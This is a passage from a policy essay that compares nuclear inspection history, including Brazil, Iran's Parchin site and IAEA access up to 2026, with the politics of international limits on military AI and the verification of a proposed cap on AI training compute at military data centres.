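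The IAEA has a formal version of this compromise, called managed access. It is part of the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. A state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that could help others build weapons. It can then cover equipment, switch off computer screens or limit which rooms inspectors enter, but it must still let them do what is needed to rule out undeclared nuclear work. Brazil had not signed an Additional Protocol in 2004, so it and the IAEA had to negotiate the terms of inspection at Resende under their existing agreement.

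### Why did the officers accept inspectors?

The return of civilian government explains the 1985 declaration and the presidential visits fairly well, but not the 1980 agreement. It also did not bring the Brazilian navy under control at once. The navy continued its enrichment work under Sarney, who announced its success in 1987, and binding inspections came only under his successor.

Another explanation is economic. Etel Solingen argued in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994) that leaders who want foreign trade and investment have good reason to give up suspicious nuclear programmes. This fits Menem and Collor, who opened their economies and signed the 1991 agreements, better than Alfonsín and Sarney, who began the process without much economic liberalisation.

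The Wilson Center's oral history, *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, gives more weight to trust between the presidents. In three crises, over the dam, Argentina's enrichment announcement and the Cachimbo shaft, the presidents chose to reassure each other instead of investing more in sensitive technology. Participants may remember their decisions as wiser and more deliberate than they were. The two countries had not fought each other since the nineteenth century, so reassurance was easier than it would be for India and Pakistan.

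The fourth explanation is that the most powerful officers lost very little under inspections. Brazil's navy kept its centrifuges and its submarine project. The December 1991 agreement also allows special procedures in place of ordinary inspections for nuclear material used in submarine propulsion, and Brazil began negotiating them with the IAEA in 2022. This explains why the navy did not block inspections, though it does not explain why anyone proposed them.

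These explanations are compatible and seem to cover different parts of the history. Presidents wanted reassurance and later foreign investment, while the navy's interests limited what inspectors could see. If supporters of a bomb in the air force had prevailed within the Brazilian military, the same presidents might have had much more difficulty obtaining inspections.

### The Revolutionary Guards and Iran's elected government

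Iran's Revolutionary Guards are a separate military force with their own ground troops, navy and missiles. They answer to the Supreme Leader, who is a cleric, and the elected president cannot give them orders. They own a large network of companies and help guard nuclear sites.

The president oversees the Atomic Energy Organization, the civilian body that runs Iran's declared nuclear plants. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran also had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist and Revolutionary Guards officer, led that work under the defence ministry. Inspectors therefore negotiate with diplomats and nuclear officials who may be able to give them access to a reactor but not to a military base.

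The two sides meet in the Supreme National Security Council, which is chaired by the president and includes ministers and the top commanders of the army and the Guards. Its decisions need the Supreme Leader's approval. On paper, Iran is closer to China than to Pakistan, because an unelected leader outside the armed forces commands them. American and Israeli strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026. His death may have left the Guards more independent, but this is hard to judge from outside.

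### Who took the samples at Parchin?

Parchin is a military complex southeast of Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iran had built a steel chamber there for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. Inspectors visited other parts of the complex in 2005, and in early 2012 they asked to see the building thought to contain the chamber. Iran refused for more than three years, during which satellite images showed workers altering the building, removing soil and laying asphalt.

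In July 2015, alongside the nuclear deal that limited Iran's enrichment, Iran and the IAEA made a confidential arrangement for Parchin. The Associated Press published what it described as a draft, under which Iranians would take the samples themselves. Critics in the US Congress said this let a suspect collect the evidence. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, said he knew of no comparable case.

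In September, Iranian staff wiped surfaces in the building to collect dust samples without inspectors beside them. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told critics that his experts had monitored the work, that the samples came from places of interest to the agency, and that it could vouch for their authenticity. His deputy, Tero Varjoranta, said that countries' own nationals had taken samples in more than 40 earlier cases. Amano and Varjoranta also entered the building and found it recently renovated.

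The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. In its final assessment that December, the IAEA said that its evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had been used to store chemicals, and that the alterations since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

The objection to Iranian sampling was reasonable, because cameras cannot rule out every trick. But the delay probably did more damage, because even perfect sampling could not recover what the builders had removed. Cleaning does not always remove all the evidence, though. Samples that inspectors took in 2019 at Turquzabad, a warehouse site near Tehran, contained particles of processed uranium even though Iran had emptied the site and scraped its ground.

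### Access to Iran's sites up to late 2026

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 deal. Inspectors kept their access to declared nuclear sites but lost the right to visit others at short notice. War then ended most of the remaining access:

- **June 2025:** The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.
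- **July 2025:** Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Parliament had passed it with 221 votes from the 223 members present, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*.
- **September to November 2025:** Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. On 20 November the board demanded more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.
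- **February 2026:** The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and all inspections stopped.
- **June 2026:** Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA expected to return. Iran said that key sites would stay closed until a final deal.
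- **September 2026:** By 23 votes to 3, the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action. Days later, inspectors visited Bushehr again.

The 2025 law bans new cameras, access for inspectors and reports to the IAEA, according to Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*. Only the Supreme National Security Council, which includes the Guards' commander, can decide that the conditions for cooperation exist, so the foreign minister now needs its agreement. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor as head of the IAEA, replied that the law might create duties inside Iran but could not bind the agency.

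In September 2026, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), defended the refusal to admit inspectors in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. He argued that attacks and continuing threats made safe access "materially impossible", and that treaty law allows a state to suspend an obligation in such circumstances. He also pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors first. France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied that no circumstances allow Iran to suspend safeguards, and that there was no longer a technical or nuclear-safety reason to keep inspectors out (Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*).

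Najafi's argument is strongest for periods when bombs were falling. Danger seems a weaker reason for Iran not to report how much uranium it has or where a plant is, though Iran may fear that this information would reach the countries bombing it. After an inspection of the underground plant at Fordow in May 2025, two inspectors mistakenly took pages describing its interior to Vienna. The IAEA returned the pages and said they contained nothing that compromised the site's security, but Iran withdrew its approval of both inspectors (the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). In November 2026 Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

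There is little public evidence that the Guards are responsible for the closed sites. An elected parliament passed the law almost unanimously, and an elected president signed it. There is no published record of how the commanders on the Council voted. A country under firm civilian control might also shut out inspectors after two bombing campaigns. The Cairo agreement shows that the foreign minister could get inspectors some access, at least for two months and at sites that had not been bombed.

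The harm to inspections is clearer. Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, of which the IAEA had verified 432.9 kilograms. Grossi said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency normally checks such material every month, but it has not seen the stock since the attacks. It has watched vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of the material, and it does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant there (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)).

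Inspectors call the unbroken record from cameras, seals and visits "continuity of knowledge". Once they lose it, a return visit cannot fully restore it. If they found only 420 kilograms, they might not know whether the rest was under rubble or Iran had moved it. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA proposed that Iran take gradual steps towards inspections. Iran had told the agency that month that talks could not resume under the threat of attack, and a week later the bombed sites were still closed.

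### Which of these features carry over to AI?

Some of the factors that helped or blocked nuclear inspectors had to do with officers and governments, and these would probably apply to military AI too. Inspectors also relied on the physical properties of uranium, which would be harder to replace when inspecting AI.

| Feature | Nuclear example | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers keep the project they value most | Brazil's submarine programme | Yes, if a limit leaves other military uses alone |
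| Inspectors come from a rival country | ABACC | Yes, if two rivals both accept limits |
| Panels hide secrets but not the evidence | Resende | Partly, since the secret and the evidence may be in the same files |
| Fear that inspections will help an attacker | Iran | Yes, because data centres are large, fixed targets |
| Inspectors can account for all the material | Uranium entering and leaving a plant | For chips, but not for software |
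| Traces remain after a clean-up | Turquzabad | No equivalent for chips |

Because a kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, inspectors who find all 440.9 kilograms of Iran's stock know that none of it is in a secret plant. But an army could delete a forbidden AI model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive in an officer's safe. Inspectors who found one copy would still not know how many others existed.

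Chips are more like centrifuges, because inspectors can count them and an army cannot easily replace them. But a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that only forecast the weather. At Parchin, altering the site took building work that satellites could photograph, and inspectors still found two particles of uranium. An army could erase a training run's files without any work visible from outside the building. Inspectors who arrived three years later would need records made while the chips were running, and a way to check that the army had not altered those records.

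## International agreements on military AI: who negotiates and who can deliver

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Putnam compared diplomacy to a game played at two tables. At one table, a negotiator bargains with foreign governments. At the other, the negotiator faces the people at home who can block the result, such as legislators, ministers or generals. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the agreements that these people would accept. Two countries can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

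Suppose India and Pakistan are negotiating limits on AI in military drones, and the proposals run from 0 (no limits) to 10 (full inspections). India wants at least 4. Pakistan's foreign ministry would accept anything up to 7, but its army would not carry out anything above 3. The diplomats could sign an agreement at 5, but the army would ignore it.

Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government signs an agreement in good faith and then cannot make its own institutions comply, as opposed to voluntary defection, where it could comply but prefers not to. The US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles, which President Woodrow Wilson had signed, was public. An army can block an agreement much more quietly by leaving its orders unchanged, and the foreign ministry may be among the last to find out.

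When a state breaks an agreement, other governments often can't tell whether its negotiators chose to break it or were overruled. Iran's Cairo agreement on nuclear inspections lasted two months. Others in Tehran may have overruled the foreign minister who signed it, or he may have agreed with them. Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate how stubborn their generals are, because saying the army will never accept a deal can win them a better offer.

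### How five countries have voted

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which have produced three non-binding documents. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023. The UN General Assembly has passed non-binding resolutions on military AI, autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command.

In the table, "not opposed" means a country voted yes or did not vote, because the published summaries name only countries that voted against or abstained. "Probably" and "none known" mark less certain entries.

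| Document or meeting | Pakistan | Egypt | Myanmar | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Probably endorsed | None known | None known | None known | Endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Probably endorsed | None known | None known | None known | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Endorsed | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list | Declined |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
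| Military AI, 2024 (committee vote) | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | Abstained | Not opposed |
| Military AI, 2025 | Co-sponsored | Not opposed | Not opposed | Abstained | Not opposed |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | Abstained | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Abstained | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Abstained |
| Weapons convention conference, 2026 | Wanted a binding protocol | Not a party; protested | Not a party | Not a party; open to a protocol | Open to a protocol |

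*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports the 2025 votes on military AI and autonomous weapons. The United Nations published the 2024 committee vote.

Formally, Pakistan is the most cooperative of the five. Only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña, Spain, signed the declaration there, and both the United States and China declined, according to BTW Media. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, now lists 45 countries, including Pakistan.

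REAIM (2026) asks the states that endorsed it to keep audit trails for military AI and to consider using digital forensics after an incident. It encourages them to set out clear chains of command and to appoint an official, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, to coordinate the work. It also suggests visits to military centres of excellence. Pakistan's foreign ministry could propose a visit to the army's Center for Emerging Technologies, but officers would have to approve it. There is no sign that Pakistan has appointed a coordinating official. Much of the text only asks states to "encourage" or "consider" measures, so an army that did very little would not clearly be breaking a promise.

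The General Assembly's vote on nuclear command is the best evidence that civil-military relations don't explain every country's position. According to the United Nations, the resolution demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among those that abstained. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted for it, and the opponents included Britain and France, where civilians firmly control the military.

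The United States also voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, although it did little more than arrange three days of informal talks. The US delegation objected to "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A government with full control of its army can therefore still refuse limits, even though that control would make them easier to carry out.

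### Who votes for Myanmar?

Myanmar's General Assembly votes in 2024 and 2025 are almost no evidence of its army's position, because Kyaw Moe Tun, an opponent of the junta, held the country's seat. Aung San Suu Kyi's government had appointed him, and he publicly condemned the coup in February 2021. The junta dismissed him the next day, but he kept the seat because the UN committee that checks diplomats' credentials repeatedly put off choosing between the rival claims.

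He can cast Myanmar's vote but has no authority over its army. The army regards him as a traitor, so his support for a resolution might make officers less likely to follow it. This is not quite involuntary defection, since he never claimed that the army would obey him. The government that took office in April 2026 will presumably press its own claim to the seat. Its diplomats would at least speak for the people who command the army, though that would not make their promises reliable.

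### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. For more than a decade, states have met under the convention to discuss autonomous weapons, usually understood as weapons that, once switched on, find and attack targets without further human intervention. Only the convention's 128 parties can make decisions, and they do so by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

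In September 2025 Pakistan joined 41 other parties in calling for negotiations on a new instrument. The next chance to begin them was the convention's review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, led by Brazil and Austria among others, wanted a binding treaty within a year, and a majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and it may not be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

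In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that the proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" during the final night. At about 2 a.m., the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

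The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Other diplomats suspected that Russia was playing a two-level game, citing limits set at home to resist pressure in the talks. If so, the lack of instructions was an excuse, because Moscow could have sent new ones during the week. A Pakistani diplomat who made the same claim might well be telling the truth, but foreigners would find it just as hard to check.

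China and Iran both said they were open to a new protocol, according to a Guardian account cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). But of the five countries, only China and Pakistan belong to the convention. Iran and Myanmar have not joined, and Egypt signed in 1981 but never ratified. On the last day of the talks, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of countries that are not parties. If the parties adopt a protocol in 2028, it will not bind Egypt's army unless Egypt joins.

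### What Pakistan proposed in 2025

The secretary-general asked governments in 2025 for their views on military AI, and 31 replied. In its five-page reply, Pakistan made four main requests.

First, states should commit to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan argues that deterrence depends on human perception and political judgement, and that automation could cause accidental escalation. The pledge covers only decisions on "nuclear weapons employment". Like the one Xi and Biden made in Lima, it does not restrict the use of AI for warnings and advice.

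Second, states should not use AI to attack nuclear command systems or manipulate the data in them. For example, an attacker might feed false radar tracks into a warning system. Officers might believe the tracks and launch missiles, or stop trusting their data and ignore a real attack.

Pakistan's third request is for restraint on AI that could make a pre-emptive strike more likely. It worries that AI analysis of satellite and sensor data could give a country "a false sense of confidence" that it can destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. Pakistan doesn't say which systems states should limit, which would be hard to decide because the same software can find both missile launchers and flooded villages.

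Pakistan wants a binding protocol to the weapons convention prohibiting autonomous weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with the laws of war. Pakistan's UN mission in Geneva says in its *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* that the country had already submitted its own proposal for such an instrument. In the expert talks, Pakistan and Austria have argued that the laws of war already implicitly require human control, as Bruun and colleagues report, but the United States disagrees.

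Pakistan wants to negotiate the three nuclear measures in the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that works by consensus. Pakistan also suggests that the General Assembly keep a catalogue of military AI, using information that states volunteer.

### Caution or cheap diplomacy?

There are good reasons to think Pakistan means what it says. India spends roughly eight times as much on its armed forces and is more likely to be first with the AI that Pakistan fears. As the weaker country, Pakistan has an interest in rules that keep its nuclear weapons from becoming easy to find. It has also been consistent. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, when American drones were striking its territory and long before military AI was a popular subject at the UN. Defence Minister Khawaja Asif repeated the concern about AI without human control at the Security Council in 2025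 (Arab News, *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI*, 2025), and Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar did the same a year later.

The army may have written part of the submission. The military-run Strategic Plans Division has traditionally prepared Pakistan's arms-control positions, and the argument about pre-emptive strikes is one its officers would make. If they did write it, foreign governments should take the nuclear proposals more seriously, because the people proposing them would also carry them out.

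But Pakistan would give up very little. There is no public evidence that it plans to let software decide on nuclear use, so promising not to would require no known change in its plans. A protocol on weapons without human control would also leave most of the army's AI unrestricted. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) criticizes proposed definitions that cover only "full autonomy", as many do, because they exclude most of the systems armies now use. A targeting aid that scores buildings for an officer to approve would probably remain legal, even if the officer approved every recommendation within seconds.

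Pakistan risks even less by making its proposals at the Conference on Disarmament, which has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. Since 2009 Pakistan has used the consensus rule there to hold up talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, arguing that such a treaty would lock in India's advantage. A government that wanted a treaty quickly would probably take its proposals elsewhere. But the Conference includes India and all the other nuclear-armed states, and Pakistan would gain little from a treaty that India could ignore.

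Pakistan's abstention on the nuclear command resolution is evidence, but not proof, that it was insincere about its own proposal. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control over nuclear use in 2022 and still voted against the resolution. China abstained a year after making a similar commitment with the United States. The resolution also covers whole command and communication systems, while Pakistan's proposal covers only the decision to use a weapon. Pakistan may have abstained because of that difference, or because it did not want to accept limits before India did.

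The submission also doesn't mention the Pakistani air force's or army's AI centre, offer inspections, or identify who in Pakistan would make the services comply. Dar's speech in September 2026 didn't discuss Pakistan's own forces either. Gilani (2026), in *Pakistan Urges Measures to Keep AI Out of Global Arms Race*, reports that Dar asked for human control and said that AI rules must not become a way to deny technology to developing countries.

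Both explanations seem partly right. Pakistan is describing dangers that its officers worry about and proposing limits that would mostly constrain India. That is normal in arms control, and it makes the army's compliance more likely. If India accepted a ban on AI attacks against nuclear command systems, Pakistan's generals would have a strong reason to honor it too. They would have much less reason to follow a rule that protected Pakistani civilians from a targeting aid, because no rival would be offering anything in return.

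Pakistan could show that it is serious about its AI proposals without waiting for India or the UN. The army chief could publish an order barring software from authorising nuclear use. The army would give up almost nothing, and the order would be the first public evidence connecting one of those proposals to Pakistan's chain of command.

### Defence exemptions in European law

The two best-known sets of binding international rules on AI mostly exclude military uses. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 members, opened an AI convention for signature the same year. The convention excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it when they are protecting their national-security interests, though they must still respect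 human rights law and democratic institutions.

Neither set of rules governs what the armies of Pakistan, Egypt or Myanmar do at home. The rules still matter because other governments may copy them, and because the Council of Europe can invite non-European countries to join its convention.

Both exemptions depend on what a system is for, so they do not exempt an army as an organisation. This is sensible where soldiers do civilian work. The table shows what would happen if a military-dominated state adopted the same tests.

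| System run by an army | Under the EU's test | Under the Council of Europe's test |
|---|---|---|
| Software that recommends targets | Exempt | Excluded |
| Face recognition at highway checkpoints | Covered as policing, unless its only purpose is defence or national security | Covered, unless the state connects it with its national-security interests |
| Hiring software at an army-owned cement company | Covered | Covered if the company acts for the state; otherwise the country may choose other measures |

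The second row is where an army could do the most damage to the rules, because someone has to decide whether a checkpoint is there to catch car thieves or to protect the state. A regulator or judge could question the army's answer in most of Europe, but nobody could in Myanmar. Egypt's security bodies, which may widen their own exemption from the data protection law, would probably expect to decide this too.

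The EU's word "exclusively" would help a little, because a population database used both to issue identity cards and to find deserters has a civilian purpose and would stay under the rules. But the army could copy the records into a second database and say the copy was only for national security. A government could also move an ordinary data centre to military ownership, which would make it much harder for a regulator to find out what the computers were doing.

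A treaty for such countries could list functions that it always covers, such as identity registers, policing, hospitals and hiring, no matter who runs them. A state that wanted to exempt a system used for one of these functions would have to explain why in writing to a body outside its armed forces. The explanation might be false, but the other parties would at least know that the system existed.

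### Who should sign?

If the foreign ministry does not control the army, the most obvious remedy is to have a general sign the agreement as well. The law of treaties allows this, because a government can authorise anyone in writing to sign for it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can sign without such authorisation.

Agreements signed by military officers have a poor record in South Asia. In December 1972, an Indian and a Pakistani general signed the maps that marked the Line of Control in Kashmir. A later Pakistani army chief, Pervez Musharraf, sent soldiers across the line at Kargil, although he knew his predecessors had accepted it.

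Agreements that civilians signed have sometimes done better. In December 1988 the foreign secretaries of India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Benazir Bhutto had been Pakistan's prime minister for less than a month, and the army had kept most of the power over nuclear policy. The two countries have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, even in years when they were close to war. The agreement protected the army's own facilities, which gave it good reason to comply, and this seems to have mattered more than who signed.

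Including officers in a delegation is a good way to learn what the army wants before anyone signs. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that military leaders, diplomats and AI researchers need to work together on these risks. Officers can also tell diplomats what weapons their own side has. John Newhouse recounts in *Cold Dawn* (1973) that during the American-Soviet arms talks, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on his own delegation, who were not supposed to know about the weapons they were negotiating to limit.

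The disadvantage is that officers in the room can veto an idea before civilians have properly considered it. A ministry that has to clear every proposal with a general may propose only what the army already planned to do.

A treaty could also require each government to order its armed forces to comply and to give the other governments a copy of the order within, for example, 90 days. The copy would show the date, the rank of the officer who issued the order and the kinds of system it covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since it obliges its members to pass national measures and appoint a national authority. In Pakistan, the Chief of the Defense Forces could issue the order himself, or the cabinet could make a rule with the same legal priority. If 90 days passed without an order, the other governments would know that the commitment had stalled.

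A published order is easier to check than a private assurance, but a commander could send his units a different one. The published order would still help honest officers and ministers, who could point to it when someone asked them to ignore it.

Direct agreements between armies are the fastest remedy but also the narrowest. The Indian and Pakistani directors-general of military operations announced the renewed Kashmir ceasefire in 2021, and it largely held until the spring of 2025. The same officers could agree to tell each other when a drone malfunctions or crosses the border by mistake. They wouldn't need a definition of AI, which diplomats have failed to agree on for years. But an agreement between two officers can end when one changes his mind, and their ministers may not know exactly what they agreed.

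Of these remedies, a call between officers is clearly best for a drone that has lost its way. A lasting limit on targeting software needs ministers to sign, officers to advise them and a published order to follow. A general's signature adds the least, because the order already shows that the army has accepted the agreement and sets out in more detail what soldiers must do.

### Does this legitimise military rule?

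A foreign government that asks for the army chief's signature publicly signals that the elected government can't guarantee an agreement by itself. That may be true, but the request could further weaken civilian control by making it harder for ministers to claim authority over the army's AI and by letting the army chief present himself as the man foreigners trust. In June 2025 President Trump received Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, at the White House without any of the country's civilian leaders. A series of AI agreements made in the same way could turn this informal practice into an accepted right of the military.

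Supporters of direct contact can reply that the army already has the power, and that refusing to talk to it does not give civilians any of it. During the fighting in May 2025, the US secretary of state telephoned Munir to try to stop the shooting. Calling only people who could not order a halt would have been irresponsible. An agreement that prevents an accidental war also protects the civilians whose government the army has pushed aside.

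The reply is convincing for hotlines and incident reports, because they give an army no new authority. It is much less convincing for treaties, because having a general sign one treats him as a representative of the nation. A government can avoid most of the problem by having ministers sign and requiring the army's order to cite the cabinet decision it carries out. The general would still show that he accepts the agreement, but as a subordinate.

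This solution is hardly available in Myanmar, because the former commander is now the president and no independent cabinet could instruct the army. Southeast Asian governments have kept him out of their summits since 2021 to avoid endorsing his rule. They could still accept, for example, a technical channel between air forces to prevent collisions with drones near the Thai border. They could do so while refusing to sign anything that calls his government's tracking of its own people responsible AI.

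## Checking a limit on AI training at a military data centre

Several groups have drafted international limits on large AI training runs. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a complete treaty. They fear that AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity. Their main rules are:

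- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or retrain an existing one with more than 10²³.
- A run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared building that inspectors can monitor.
- Each country gives a new international body a register of these chips within 120 days, with their locations and any serial numbers.
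- An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can order an inspection of a suspected site if both members agree.

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, a leading model of early 2025. The proposed limit is about a quarter of that. The largest training runs have since passed 10²⁶ operations.

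Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. But the draft is specific enough to test on a country like Egypt, where the army has its own data centres and companies. Suppose Egypt joined and its defence ministry kept 5,000 AI chips out of the register. There is no evidence that the ministry has such a cluster.

### What could 5,000 hidden chips do?

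An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is that they achieve 40 per cent of this speed:

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 58 days and one of 10²⁶ takes about 580 days. The cluster would reach the proposed limit of 10²⁴ in less than six days, so inspectors who visited once a month could easily miss an entire run of that size.

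The same arithmetic gives the smallest site inspectors would have to find. The last two columns assume that the army is willing to wait a year and that each chip draws about 1 kilowatt.

| Limit on a training run | Time for 5,000 chips to reach it | Chips that reach it in a year | Power they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 6 days | 80 | 0.08 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 58 days | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |
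| 10²⁶ | 19 months | 8,000 | 8 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 16 years | 80,000 | 80 megawatts |

A strict limit is therefore much harder to check than a loose one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposals, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls. A limit of 10²⁷ would be easier to enforce, but it would allow almost every model that companies have trained so far.

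Inspectors must also find smaller sites as time passes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that needed 800 chips for a year would need about 270 if it were trained a year later. Their draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. An army could also train one model on chips spread over several bases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

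### Sales records and declarations

Sales records are a good place to start because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The 5,000 chips in the example would be about 0.5% of that million.

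Inspectors may also know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. In Egypt, a military company that sells cement could buy the chips and install them on any land the army controls. Records may not show the real owner of smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Ansari rated 20 methods by how ready they are. Governments could analyse trade data now, and a register that tracks each chip from the factory needs engineering but no new science. Chips could also help prove where they are by replying to a signal from a server at a known location. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. But armies often keep their computers off the internet, so the chips in them could not reply. Inspectors would then know that a chip was missing but not where it had gone.

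Declarations give inspectors a list of computing clusters to compare with other evidence, though they don't reveal undeclared clusters on their own. Requiring them also makes an undeclared cluster a violation, even if nobody can prove what it was used for.

In a military-dominated state, the office that fills in the register may not know about all the chips it should list. Egypt's communications ministry could list the chips in P1, the government data centre, and omit those at the defence ministry's headquarters because it did not know about them. The false register would then be a case of involuntary defection. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring a separate declaration from each armed service, including any that claims to have no chips, so that an officer is responsible for the answer.

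Secrecy law is another obstacle. Egypt's Law 313 of 1956 restricts the release of information about the armed forces without permission from military intelligence, so parliament might have to change the law before anyone could complete the form. The army might also object to giving foreigners the coordinates of its buildings. The START treaty of 1991 is a precedent, since it had the United States and the Soviet Union confidentially exchange the locations and site plans of their strategic weapons, but both countries had nuclear weapons to deter an attack on those sites and Egypt does not.

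### Satellites and electricity records

Analysts can look for data centres by satellite without the army's permission, and they identify them mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

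There is little evidence of how well this works. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open-source program, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, and the 5,000 chips would draw about 5 megawatts, so the sample included no site of that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an army could also hide its chips underground or on a base that already has large chillers.

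Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the armed forces would have to let them into Egyptian airspace. Electricity records can reveal a data centre because it uses nearly the same amount of power day and night. Inspectors need the electricity company's help to use these records, and a site with its own power station, like the backup centre for P1, may not appear in them.

Ansari considers power monitoring ready for finding large sites, but not for telling AI training from other heavy computing. No published study has measured how often the method would raise a false alarm.

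### Getting inspectors inside

An inspector inside the building can see at once that it is a data centre and can count the chips. Inspection is the most mature method, and Ansari rates it ready to use. Its main limits are that inspectors must already suspect the site and that they see only what is there on the day they visit.

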